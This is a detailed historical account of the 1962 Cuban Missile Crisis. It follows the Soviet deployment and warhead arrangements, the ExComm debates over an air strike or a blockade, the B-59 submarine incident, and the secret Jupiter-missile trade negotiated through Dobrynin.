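- The missile troops came last, in the season of heaviest rain.

The cover stories were careless too. *Pravda* described the survey party as civil aviation specialists, but in Cuba they were supposed to pass as agricultural specialists. Nobody had told the Soviet embassy to expect them, and they waited for three hours at Havana airport.

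The secrecy worked while the missiles were moving. Crews unloaded them only at night in blacked-out ports. Cuban police staged road accidents to keep people off the routes, and columns of heavy Cuban vehicles set off in other directions as decoys. The Soviet drivers wore Cuban uniforms and had orders not to speak Russian. But the launch sites were fixed and could be photographed from the air. Statsenko calculated that Cuban radar had detected only about a fifth of the American reconnaissance flights between August and 22 October. The Soviet anti-aircraft units were ready by 1 October but, for reasons Statsenko did not understand, were not allowed to switch on their radar until 26 October. By then an American U-2 had photographed the sites.

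Khrushchev could have learned in June that the plan would not work. At a meeting in Moscow, Aleksei Dementyev, the Soviet military adviser in Cuba, began to tell him that the missiles could not be hidden from U-2s. According to Radchenko and Zubok, Malinovsky kicked Dementyev under the table to shut him up. In July the survey officers reported the problem to their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. The General Staff was unwilling to reopen a plan that he and the whole Presidium had signed.

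Statsenko sent his full report on 18 December, weeks after the missiles had left. His covering letter (Statsenko 1962, *Letter, General-Major Igor Demyanovich Statsenko, Commander of the 51st Missile Division*) was addressed to Biryuzov, who was still commander-in-chief of the missile forces and had vouched for the hiding places. Biryuzov then gave Malinovsky his own explanation (Biryuzov 1962, *Report, S. Biryuzov to Marshal of the Soviet Union*). He blamed the troops for a careless attitude to concealment and did not mention the palm trees as hiding places. He agreed with Statsenko about the General Staff, writing that its extreme centralisation had stifled initiative lower down.

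### What had arrived by late October

The first six R-12s reached the port of Casilda on 9 September. When Kennedy announced the quarantine on 22 October, 24 of the 35 ships meant for the missile division had unloaded. None of the R-14 missiles had arrived, and the ships carrying them turned back. The R-14 warheads did reach Cuba on the freighter *Aleksandrovsk*, which docked on 25 October but never unloaded them.

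| | Plan of 24 May | In Cuba by late October |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 launchers | 24 | 24 |
| R-14 launchers | 16 | none ready, sites under construction |
| R-12 missiles | 36 | 36, plus 6 for training |
| R-14 missiles | 24 | none |
| Warheads for R-12s | 36 | 36 |
| Warheads for R-14s | 24 | 24, still on board ship |
| Warheads for FKR cruise missiles | 80 | 80 |
| Warheads for Luna rockets | none | 12 |
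| Nuclear bombs for Il-28 aircraft | none | 6 |
| Military personnel | about 44,000 | about 42,000 |

Statsenko reported that his division could fire from all 24 launchers by 27 October. This is hard to reconcile with the Soviet missile commander's later statement that only six to eight missiles were ready on 28 October. Different meanings of "ready" may explain part of the gap. Statsenko wrote that one regiment would need ten hours to fire after receiving the order and the other two would need 14 to 16 hours, longer than the six to eight hours American intelligence estimated. He also had an interest in showing that his men had finished on time. His figure is best read as the number of launchers that could have fired within a day.

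The delay came partly from a shortage of fuelling equipment and partly from the distance between the missiles and their warheads. Beloborodov's men kept the R-12 warheads at a depot near Bejucal, south of Havana, between 110 and 480 km from the regiments. Warheads for other weapons went as far as the mountains near Guantánamo, over 1,100 km from the port. Heat threatened to damage the warheads, so the men cooled the stores with household air conditioners and ice from the food industry. On the night of 26 to 27 October they drove the warheads for the most distant regiment to its launch sites. American intelligence did not find any of the warheads during the crisis, although it assumed that those for the long-range missiles were in Cuba.

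### Who could fire the nuclear weapons

From the start, the plan included tactical weapons, which are short-range weapons for use in battle. On 7 September Khrushchev added warheads for the Luna, a battlefield rocket, and atomic bombs for six Il-28s. He rejected Malinovsky's proposal to send 18 R-11M nuclear missiles as well. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads in Cuba. Some of the cruise missile warheads came ashore from the *Aleksandrovsk* only on the nights of 26 to 28 October, when Khrushchev was already moving towards withdrawing the larger missiles.

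Only Moscow could order the use of the R-12s and R-14s, as American intelligence had concluded. Malinovsky and Zakharov stated this in their 8 September instructions to General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba. The National Security Archive believes that the crews could not have fired the missiles without codes from Moscow.

The rules for the tactical weapons are less certain. On 8 September, Malinovsky's staff drafted a second order that would have let Pliyev use them against an American attack if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of Anadyr, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the commanders the same authority orally before they left, and other veterans agreed. Radchenko and Zubok doubt that the commanders had this authority.

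The instructions that Malinovsky did sign are evidence against Gribkov's account. Under them, only the Soviet government could decide to fight, and the cruise missile regiment near Guantánamo was to strike the American naval base there "upon signal from the General Staff". On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with all his forces except Statsenko's missiles and Beloborodov's warheads. Five days later he categorically forbade the use of tactical nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow.

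The National Security Archive takes this last telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, because Moscow would have had less need to forbid something its officers did not think they were allowed to do. But the telegram could equally have been a reminder of the existing rule at a moment when an invasion seemed close. On the written evidence, Pliyev probably had no formal authority to use the weapons on his own. But his men could physically fire them, and might have disobeyed a ban from Moscow once American troops were ashore. Beloborodov thought the Soviet forces were outnumbered ten to one in conventional arms and could have stopped a massive assault only with nuclear weapons. American planners saw a Luna launcher in photographs taken on 25 October, but discounted the possibility that it had a nuclear warhead.

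## Discovery, blockade and the risk of war, 14 to 27 October 1962

Kennedy promised to act against Soviet missiles in Cuba before he knew that any were there. Republicans led by Senator Kenneth Keating were calling his Cuba policy timid, and congressional elections were two months away. On 4 September 1962 he declared that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union placed offensive weapons on the island, according to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. He spoke on the subject again on 13 September. Between the two statements, and two days after the first R-12 missiles reached Cuba, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet rockets were so powerful that the country did not need launch sites beyond its own borders.

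The warnings came too late to prevent the deployment, which Khrushchev had decided on in May, and may have made it more dangerous. Morgan links the news of Kennedy's first statement to Khrushchev's decision on 7 September to send more tactical nuclear weapons. On 16 October, Kennedy wondered whether his mistake had been failing to speak before the summer.

Soviet officials also gave private assurances. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that Moscow would not put such weapons in Cuba. "Now either he's lying or doesn't know," the president said. Robert thought Dobrynin did not know. The CIA (1964) titled one part of its study of the crisis "The Use of the Flat Lie".

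### The flight of 14 October

Until September, American U-2s photographed central Cuba twice a month. Then one U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, and China shot down another flown by Taiwan. On 10 September a small group under McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, decided that flights over the centre of the island were too risky for the time being. For five weeks the aircraft kept to the edges and photographed at an angle, and four such flights found nothing. Morgan thinks a flight over San Cristóbal might have photographed the first missiles on 15 September, which would have left more time for diplomacy.

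American intelligence did not expect missiles either. In an estimate of 19 September, the CIA reasoned that the Soviet Union had never stationed strategic missiles abroad. In fact it had kept some in East Germany for six months in 1959. CIA analysts had reported this in January 1961, but the agency apparently overlooked their report when it prepared the estimate. John McCone, the agency's director, disagreed with his staff because he could not see why the Soviets would fill Cuba with anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something there to protect.

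The photographs of 14 October proved McCone right. Analysts found two missile sites about 50 nautical miles from Havana that were "in the early stages of deployment", according to a CIA memorandum that Alpha History reproduces. Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October, and the president's advisers met before noon. The group became known as the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council). Kennedy secretly recorded its meetings, so historians can follow much of the argument word for word.

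That evening General Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, estimated that the missiles could all be operational within two weeks, and one might be ready much sooner. He believed they burned solid fuel, because the photographs showed no equipment for liquid oxygen. He was wrong about the fuel, but his two-week estimate fell only three days after the date Statsenko reported.

### Whether the missiles changed the military balance

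That evening Bundy asked how seriously the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff the same question that afternoon, and they had answered "substantially". "My own personal view is, not at all," McNamara said, according to the transcript in the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*.

General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took a position between the two. He conceded that these were just a few more missiles aimed at the United States, but he thought they could strengthen a Soviet strike, and nobody knew how many more would follow. Kennedy was inclined to agree with McNamara about the missiles already there. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he said. He worried more that the Soviet Union would keep adding missiles until an attack on Cuba became too risky, and would then put pressure on Berlin.

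Garthoff's estimate of 27 October partly supports both the Chiefs and McNamara. The Soviet Union had too few ICBMs to cover all the American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The missiles in Cuba made up the shortfall and could hit another 26 American ICBMs and over 100 B-47 bombers. As the Chiefs had said, this substantially increased what a surprise attack could destroy. But Garthoff doubted that it would tempt Moscow into war, which is close to what McNamara seems to have meant. The Chiefs were more concerned with how many American weapons would survive an attack, while McNamara was asking whether the United States could still deter one, and on that question he had the stronger argument.

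### Kennedy's promise, and the missiles in Turkey

Kennedy's own warnings gave him a reason to risk a war over the missiles already in Cuba, even if they made little military difference. "Last month I said we weren't going to," he told the group, meaning that he had said he would not allow them. He added that he should have said the United States did not care. But since he had given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger.

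After the president left, McNamara said more bluntly that he did not think there was a military problem. He called the missiles a "domestic, political problem", because the administration had said it would act if Cuba acquired the means to attack the United States. Edwin Martin, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, argued that accepting the missiles would do more psychological harm than the missiles themselves. Robert Kennedy imagined Castro threatening to fire them if American troops went into Venezuela.

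Kennedy seems to have drawn his line where he did not expect Khrushchev to cross it, so the promise would have seemed to carry little risk in September. How much of the crisis the promise caused is less clear. Keating would have attacked the president for tolerating the missiles even if he had promised nothing, and Taylor told the group that missiles in Cuba meant far more to Americans than missiles in the Soviet Union. Accepting the missiles would have been very damaging for Kennedy in any case, but the promise probably made him feel that he could not accept them at all.

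The Jupiters came up twice that day. At the midday meeting, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, passed on McCone's idea that Khrushchev wanted Americans to learn what it was like to live under medium-range missiles. Rusk also mentioned the American nuclear weapons in Turkey. Kennedy asked how many there were, and an adviser, probably McNamara, said about fifteen Jupiters, according to the transcript published by the JFK Library.

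In the evening Kennedy was still puzzled about what Khrushchev gained. He said it was as if the United States suddenly began to put "a major number of MRBMs" (medium-range ballistic missiles) in Turkey, which would be "goddam dangerous". "Well, we did, Mr. President," someone answered. The transcript lists the speaker as Bundy, with a question mark. Kennedy replied that this had been five years ago, in a different period.

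NATO's decision was that old, but the missiles had become operational under Kennedy, and he can hardly have forgotten asking in August how to remove them. Perhaps he did not consider fifteen missiles "a major number". It is more telling that his example of a reckless deployment was one his own government had made, and that he did not notice this at first. Khrushchev had made the same comparison between Cuba and Turkey in the spring.

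### Air strike, invasion or blockade

The advisers discussed several ways of dealing with the missiles at two meetings on 16 October. The figures below come from those meetings. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

| Option | Scale | What it would achieve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on the missiles only | from 50 to several hundred sorties | destroy the missiles found so far | left aircraft that could hit back |
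| General air strike | 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days | destroy aircraft and air defences too | likely to lead to an invasion |
| Invasion | 90,000 to 250,000 troops, about a week after the first strike | remove the missiles and Castro | Soviet retaliation, perhaps in Berlin |
| Blockade and open surveillance | searches of ships bound for Cuba | stop further weapons | left the missiles in place |

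The Chiefs would rather have done nothing than carry out the narrow strike, according to notes of their discussion in the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. A narrow strike would use up the advantage of surprise and leave Cuba with aircraft that could bomb Florida, where the United States had almost no defence against low-flying planes. McNamara also wanted any strike to include the airfields, and expected it to kill perhaps two or three thousand Cubans.

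Kennedy was reluctant to give up the narrow strike. He thought it was easier to defend politically, and believed that once American aircraft were attacking airfields across the island, it would be hard to argue against invading. Bundy agreed that the response should be in proportion to the offense. But Robert Kennedy pointed out that the Soviet Union could bring in new missiles six months later. The United States would then need a blockade anyway, and might have to sink Soviet ships to enforce it.

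A surprise attack also meant not telling allies beforehand. Rusk feared that NATO would crumble if its members learned only afterwards of a decision that could bring a Soviet attack on them. Yet any announcement would give the missile crews time to hide their weapons or get them ready to fire. Douglas Dillon, now the treasury secretary, thought a sudden strike was safer, because a long public build-up would push Moscow into promising retaliation, while a quick strike might let it back off.

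The blockade began as part of a plan McNamara proposed that evening. The United States would watch Cuba constantly, stop further offensive weapons at sea, and threaten a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union if anyone prepared to launch the missiles already there. He admitted that the plan did not sound very acceptable, but told his colleagues to "wait until you work on the others".

How soon the missiles would be ready affected all of these choices. At midday McNamara had asked the group to agree that any air strike must come before the sites were operational. After that, he said, nobody could be sure of destroying every missile before its crew fired it, and he would strongly advise against attacking. Rusk was not convinced that this was the critical point. He argued that the Soviets would know that launching even one missile would start a general nuclear war. McNamara replied that Washington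 did not know what communications Moscow had with the sites or how tightly it controlled the warheads. The Soviet records now available support Rusk's view on the long-range missiles, but McNamara could not have known this.

General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air attack, told Kennedy on 21 October that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. That would have left two to four of the 36 live R-12s in Cuba, each with a one-megaton warhead. Kennedy by then preferred the blockade. It would kill fewer people and give Khrushchev time to think, and Kennedy could still order a strike if it failed. He announced the blockade the next evening.

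### What the blockade did

Soviet ships began turning back within two days. On 25 October, Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, reported that apparently only tankers were still heading for Cuba. One of them, the *Bucharest*, had told the US Navy when asked that it was carrying petroleum (Hilsman (1962), in *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay*), and Kennedy let it through. Despite the blockade, construction at the missile sites continued "at a rapid pace", according to the CIA's report of 28 October, *The Crisis USSR/Cuba* (1962).

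The blockade had achieved more than Washington realised. Garthoff expected the first four R-14 launchers to be usable in an emergency by 15 November and at least twelve to be fully operational by mid-December. He conceded that the blockade might have stopped another four. But the R-14 missiles had been turned back at sea, so none of these launchers had missiles to fire.

By 27 October American intelligence believed that most of the R-12s were ready, so McNamara's condition for an air strike could no longer be met. Yet Kennedy had told the military to be ready for air strikes and an invasion on 29 or 30 October. David Gibson, a sociologist whose study of the recordings Morgan discusses, argues that the group could agree on a blockade only because its members stopped talking about certain risks, including the risk that they would have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire if the blockade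 failed. By the last weekend of October they were close to having to do so.

### Where control slipped

On 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft crew in eastern Cuba tracked a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to shoot at these aircraft, but the crew feared that the photographs would help an invasion that everyone on the island expected. They called headquarters for permission to fire, and Lieutenant General Grechko gave it while his superior, General Pliyev, was out. The crew fired a missile, which killed Anderson. Malinovsky later told Pliyev that the action had been "too hasty", but nobody was punished.

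Kennedy had said earlier that he would answer such an attack by striking the site responsible. He decided not to, because a strike would kill Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was offering terms. His advisers could not explain why Moscow would negotiate and shoot at the same time. On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on a flight to sample the air for traces of nuclear tests. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles escorted it home.

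The most disputed incident happened that evening near the blockade line, where American warships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It was one of four diesel submarines on their way to Cuba, each with 21 ordinary torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo. The Americans had been dropping practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to signal it to surface. They had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but there is no evidence that it reached the submarines. The charges sounded like an attack to the men inside B-59, where the temperature in some compartments was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius.

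Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo while they were still submerged. Orlov said Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped talk Savitsky out of it. According to Peace News, two other officers on board, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also remembered an order to prepare the torpedo and a change of mind.

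Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that the danger came later. In his account, Savitsky came up to the conning tower, met searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft, and decided that the war had begun. He called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway with his equipment. During the delay, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

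Arkhipov's own account is more guarded. At a Moscow conference in 1997, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells around the boat. He said that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and treated the encounter as war. He presented this only as a possibility, did not mention his own part, and avoided the word "nuclear" except when quoting a headline. He was angry that a journalist had published the story, so he had a motive to play it down.

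Serhii Plokhy, a historian at Harvard, reconciles most of these accounts by saying that Savitsky gave the order twice, once under water and once on the surface. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Plokhy adds that an American ensign on the destroyer *Cony* flashed an apology by searchlight, which Arkhipov read and passed on. If there were two orders, Ketov's claim that the message never reached the torpedo officer could apply only to the second. It seems likely that Savitsky gave some order to ready the torpedo. The popular story, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone said no, is less certain, and Plokhy does not confirm that there was a vote.

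### How close was war?

In *Nuclear Folly*, Plokhy writes that the two leaders avoided nuclear war after making "almost every mistake conceivable", as quoted in The American Scholar. He thinks a shared fear of nuclear weapons saved them, but that neither had much control over events by the end.

Theodore Voorhees, a Washington lawyer, agrees about the fear but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* he argues that neither leader intended to start a nuclear war and that much of their language was posturing. Each had the authority to settle the dispute himself, and they did so within days. Voorhees compares this to October 1961, when some sixty Soviet and American tanks faced each other at the Berlin Wall and the two leaders ended the standoff within hours. He sees the U-2 incident the same way, because Khrushchev was furious at the officer who fired and Kennedy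 did not retaliate. Cockburn (2021), in *Defensive, Not Aggressive*, doubts that the book will change the minds of most historians, who think the world was on the brink of nuclear war.

Voorhees is persuasive about what the two leaders wanted, but less persuasive about their control over everyone else. History News Network's largely sympathetic review, *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020), makes this objection. The Soviet embassy in Washington had no direct telephone or radio link to the Kremlin, so it sent coded messages by commercial telegram, which could take 8 to 12 hours to arrive. Voorhees presumes that Savitsky knew what the practice depth charges meant, but the historian Michael Dobbs found that Moscow never told the submarine crews.

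An American invasion would have tested this control much more severely. Soviet troops had positioned three cruise missiles with 14-kiloton warheads near the American base at Guantánamo. The missiles had no locks, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have fired one. Morgan believes at least one Soviet commander would have used a tactical nuclear weapon against a landing, and the United States would have answered with its own. He assumes Pliyev at first had authority to use these weapons, which is doubtful. His argument does not depend on that assumption, however, because Grechko had the U-2 shot down without permission.

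The estimate of danger therefore depends heavily on whether Kennedy would have attacked on 29 or 30 October if Khrushchev had refused to settle. On 28 October, before news of the agreement arrived, the Joint Chiefs prepared a list of further measures, up to an all-out invasion (National Security Archive, *Defense Department Deletes Khrushchev's Public Statements about Jupiter Missiles in Turkey*, 2014). But Kennedy had just chosen not to retaliate for the loss of a plane and its pilot, and on the recordings of 27 October he repeatedly raises the idea of giving up the Jupiters instead of attacking.

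## The secret trade of the missiles, 25 to 28 October 1962

By 27 October Kennedy had been hearing proposals to trade away the Jupiters for ten days. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, made the first on 17 October, writing to him that world opinion would equate the American bases in Turkey with the Soviet bases in Cuba. Stevenson urged him to make clear that nuclear missile bases anywhere were "negotiable before we start anything". On 20 October Stevenson proposed that the president announce, along with the quarantine, a settlement in which the United States would give up the Jupiters and its naval base at Guantánamo. The other advisers attacked him for it.

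They objected more to how he offered the trade than to the trade itself. McNamara had said the day before that the United States would at least have to give up its missile bases in Italy and Turkey. According to the minutes Bernstein quotes, Kennedy refused to give up Guantánamo or to open with an offer, but he agreed that if the Russians raised the Jupiters, he would at some point have to say he was willing to remove them. On 22 October Robert Kennedy told Arthur Schlesinger, who was helping Stevenson at the UN, "We will have to make a deal at the end." So before Khrushchev had proposed any terms, both brothers expected to concede something to get the missiles out of Cuba.

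### Lippmann's column and Ambassador Hare's cable

On 25 October the columnist Walter Lippmann proposed the exchange in the *Washington Post*. He argued that Turkey was the one place comparable to Cuba, because it was the only place where American strategic missiles stood on the Soviet frontier, and that neither base had much military value. Lippmann had no authority to speak for Kennedy, but Bernstein suggests that Soviet officials may have taken the column for a hint from the administration. Khrushchev demanded the same trade two days later, which is consistent with that suggestion. He already had the Jupiters in mind, but the column may have persuaded him that Americans would accept the trade.

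The administration was considering a trade. On 24 October George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked Raymond Hare, the ambassador in Ankara, how Turkey would react to losing its Jupiter missiles. Ball also asked whether a Polaris submarine or a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships would satisfy the Turks. Thomas Finletter, the ambassador to NATO, replied to Ball's cable that a "horse trade" would leave other allies wondering what they would have to give up next time. The ambassador in Rome thought that Italy's reaction to losing its Jupiters "would probably be manageable".

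Bernstein dates Hare's answer to 26 October, while Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, date it to the 27th. Hare thought there was a good case for the exchange "if proper means could be found", but he worried mainly about how it would look in Ankara. He wrote that the Turks were proud and did not understand compromise, a remark Burr and Nuti call ethnocentric. He added that the Turks prided themselves on not being a great power's "stooge", as they thought the Cubans were. In his view, the United States would lose a great deal if the Turks came to believe it had traded their interests "to appease an enemy".

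Hare suggested offering Turkey Polaris missiles or a share in the NATO fleet, and thought it would help if Italy gave up its Jupiters too. He also reluctantly mentioned a secret agreement with the Soviet Union that Turkey would not know about, followed by prompt dismantling of the missiles.

Other officials looked for ways to disguise a trade. Averell Harriman of the State Department favoured a general ban on placing nuclear missiles in countries without nuclear weapons. This would have covered Cuba, Turkey and Italy without an explicit trade. But any such scheme needed NATO and Turkey to agree, and Kennedy wanted work on the Cuban sites to stop within days. The secret agreement was the only idea in Hare's cable that could be arranged that quickly.

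### The letters of 26 and 27 October

Khrushchev made his first offer in a letter that did not mention Turkey. His messenger delivered it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 pm on Friday 26 October. According to the website JFK: The Last Speech, it reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours to arrive.

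In *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) compared the crisis to a knot that he and Kennedy were pulling tighter from both ends. He proposed that he would declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba carried no arms, and Kennedy would declare that the United States would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who meant to. The need for Soviet "military specialists" on the island would then disappear. Khrushchev still called the missiles defensive and did not explicitly offer to remove them, writing only that the question of destroying them would then look different.

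Most of the ExComm were relieved. Rusk thought the pledge conceded little, because the United Nations Charter and the Rio treaty already committed the United States not to invade. McCone and some of the Joint Chiefs disliked it because it would leave Castro safe.

On Saturday morning Khrushchev sent a second message and made it public. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* (Khrushchev, 1962), he offered to take the missiles out of Cuba if the United States would remove "its analogous means from Turkey". He wrote that Americans were alarmed about an island 90 miles away, but Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, and the sentries on each side could see each other. He proposed the same terms for both countries. The Soviet Union would promise not to invade Turkey, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. United Nations inspectors would visit both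 countries with their permission, and both withdrawals would be complete within a month. He also complained about American missiles in Britain and Italy, but asked the United States to remove only those in Turkey. Bernstein wonders whether Khrushchev was demanding more while keeping his demands within what Kennedy could accept.

The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* begin with the advisers trying to work out which of Khrushchev's two letters was the real offer. Kennedy thought the second would be very hard to refuse. He said any rational person, at the United Nations or elsewhere, would consider it a very fair trade, and asked how he could justify risking nuclear war over missiles of so little military value. But he regretted that Khrushchev had made the demand in public, because he could no longer talk privately to the Turks about volunteering to give up the missiles, and Turkey had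 already rejected the proposal.

Bundy said the United States could not appear to "sell out an ally" for its own interests. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, thought losing the missiles would be "anathema to the Turks" and that Moscow would next demand the removal of nuclear weapons from all NATO territory.

Hare's cable supported them about Turkey, but they had less basis for their claims about the rest of the alliance. Bernstein concludes that West Germany, Britain and probably the Netherlands would have disliked a public trade, but that Canada would have been delighted. Italy, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Norway would probably have been pleased too. Belgium's ambassador to NATO had privately suggested the same exchange on 25 October.

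Refusing the trade could also have been a far worse betrayal of Turkey than accepting it, because an American attack on Cuba might have led the Soviets to attack Turkey. That afternoon the Joint Chiefs and some other advisers suggested disabling the Jupiters, telling Moscow, and then attacking Cuba, hoping this would spare Turkey from retaliation. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson asked why they would not accept the trade if they were prepared to give up the use of the Jupiters. Kennedy pointed out that NATO would also be unhappy if he refused to discuss the exchange and then went to war.

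### The public reply and the no-invasion pledge

Kennedy sent his public answer, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962), at 8:05 pm. He first demanded that work on the missile bases stop. He then set out the terms "as I read your letter", which let him treat Khrushchev's hints as a firm proposal. The Soviet Union would remove its offensive weapons from Cuba under United Nations supervision and send no more. The United States would lift the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba".

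These assurances would take effect only once the United Nations had arrangements in place to ensure that the Soviet Union kept its side of the bargain. On the same day, Edwin Martin of the State Department told American diplomats in Latin America that Washington would feel free to act if Cuba's violations of accepted norms became flagrant. The pledge never became a treaty, so when a later administration wanted its precise wording, an official had to quote from the letters, in a document that the Office of the Historian has published.

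In the traditional account, as described by History News Network, Robert Kennedy suggested accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. But the president's reply mentioned the "other armaments" in the second letter and offered to discuss easing tension between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Bernstein finds in the minutes that the president revised the draft that afternoon to hint at later talks about the Jupiters without naming them.

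Kennedy kept a more definite promise out of the letter. After the afternoon meeting he gathered eight men in his office: his brother, Bundy, Rusk, McNamara, Ball, McNamara's deputy Roswell Gilpatric, the former ambassador to Moscow Llewellyn Thompson, and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Rusk proposed telling Khrushchev that there could be no deal over Turkey, but that the president was determined to remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. This was close to the secret agreement Hare had mentioned. In a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive, Bundy wrote that they agreed to tell nobody outside the room, and that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it. The group did not tell Johnson, who had argued for a trade a few hours earlier.

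### Two accounts of the meeting with Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 pm. Dobrynin reported to Moscow the same night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy wrote his account of the meeting for Rusk three days later in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962).

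| | Dobrynin's cable, 27 October | Robert Kennedy's memorandum, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised Turkey | Dobrynin | Dobrynin |
| Removing the Jupiters | the president was ready to agree on it with Khrushchev | "no quid pro quo", and NATO would have to decide |
| Time needed | four to five months | four or five months, in a sentence that someone crossed out by hand |
| Public link with Cuba | the president could say nothing in public | none, because there was no deal |
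| Who knew | the brothers and two or three others in Washington | not mentioned |
| No-invasion assurance | in return for halting work on the bases and making the missiles unusable | also required Cuba to stop subversion in Latin America |
| If the bases stayed | the United States might bomb them, and a real war would begin | the United States would remove them, and Russians as well as Americans might die |
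| Reply wanted | the next day, as a request | the next day, as "a statement of fact" |

Dobrynin's cable is better evidence on Turkey than Robert Kennedy's memorandum. Dobrynin wrote it within hours and had good reason to report the offer accurately, because his government was about to act on it. Kennedy wrote his memorandum after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw, when he wanted no record of a trade. Even so, he first included the same timetable. Sorensen, who edited Kennedy's posthumous memoir, later said that the diary it was based on had been "very explicit that this was part of the deal".

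The conditions made the arrangement a trade, although the word "deal" is disputed and Washington kept the right to deny making one. The United States would remove the Jupiters within about five months if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles immediately and kept quiet about the link between the two withdrawals.

According to Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy also said that if American aircraft bombed the bases, the Soviet Union would undoubtedly respond somewhere in Europe. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in a commentary reprinted by the National Security Archive, point out that this made the threat of an attack less credible, because it showed that Washington expected retaliation. They think Kennedy was asking for Khrushchev's help in avoiding an attack. This seems right, since Kennedy complained that some of the generals were "itching for a fight", and Dobrynin had never seen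 him so upset. Khrushchev later claimed in his memoirs that Kennedy had warned of a military coup, but the cable contains no such warning.

### Rusk's fallback plan

The Kennedy brothers did not expect the offer to succeed. Robert Kennedy recalled "a hope, not an expectation" that Khrushchev would back down. At the ExComm's last meeting that night, he summed up their position as waiting one more day before deciding whether to accept the Soviet trade. The president also called up 24 air reserve squadrons and warned the leaders of France and West Germany that military action might be near. Writing in 1980, Bernstein could not tell from this whether the president would have attacked Cuba or made the trade in public if the offer had failed.

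Rusk offered an answer in 1987, in a letter read at a conference of former officials and historians. He wrote that Kennedy had asked him that Saturday to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former senior United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement for U Thant, the acting secretary-general, to make. The statement called for the removal of both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. Cordier was to give it to U Thant only after a signal from Washington. Kennedy could then have accepted an appeal from the United Nations, which would have been easier to defend than giving in to a Soviet demand. Washington never sent the signal, because Khrushchev agreed the next morning to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

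The evidence for this plan is thin. Rusk described the telephone call 25 years later, when Cordier had been dead for more than a decade. Burr and Nuti note that Rusk's records of his phone calls during the crisis have not survived.

But Rusk's story fits what President Kennedy was saying on 27 October, and it would explain why Robert Kennedy spoke of postponing a decision on the Soviet offer rather than rejecting it. Rusk also had little to gain by inventing the story, because he had spent years denying any bargain over Turkey. The president probably did prepare the option, but he may not have decided to use it, since he was preparing for an attack at the same time.

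### Whether the offer changed Khrushchev's mind

At 9:00 am Washington time on Sunday 28 October, Radio Moscow announced that the Soviet Union would dismantle the weapons and take them home (Council on Foreign Relations, *TWE Remembers*). Khrushchev's message thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion" and did not raise the question of Turkey (Khrushchev, 1962, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*). Kennedy replied before the official text reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). At 11:00 am he cancelled the day's reconnaissance flights over Cuba and ordered that nobody interfere with Soviet ships (JFK Library, 1962, *NSC Executive Committee Record of Action, October 28, 1962*).

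Some historians, including Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, hold that Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he learned of the promise about Turkey. According to JFK: The Last Speech, Khrushchev had decided by 25 October to remove at least some of the missiles, and his letter of 26 October asked only for the no-invasion pledge.

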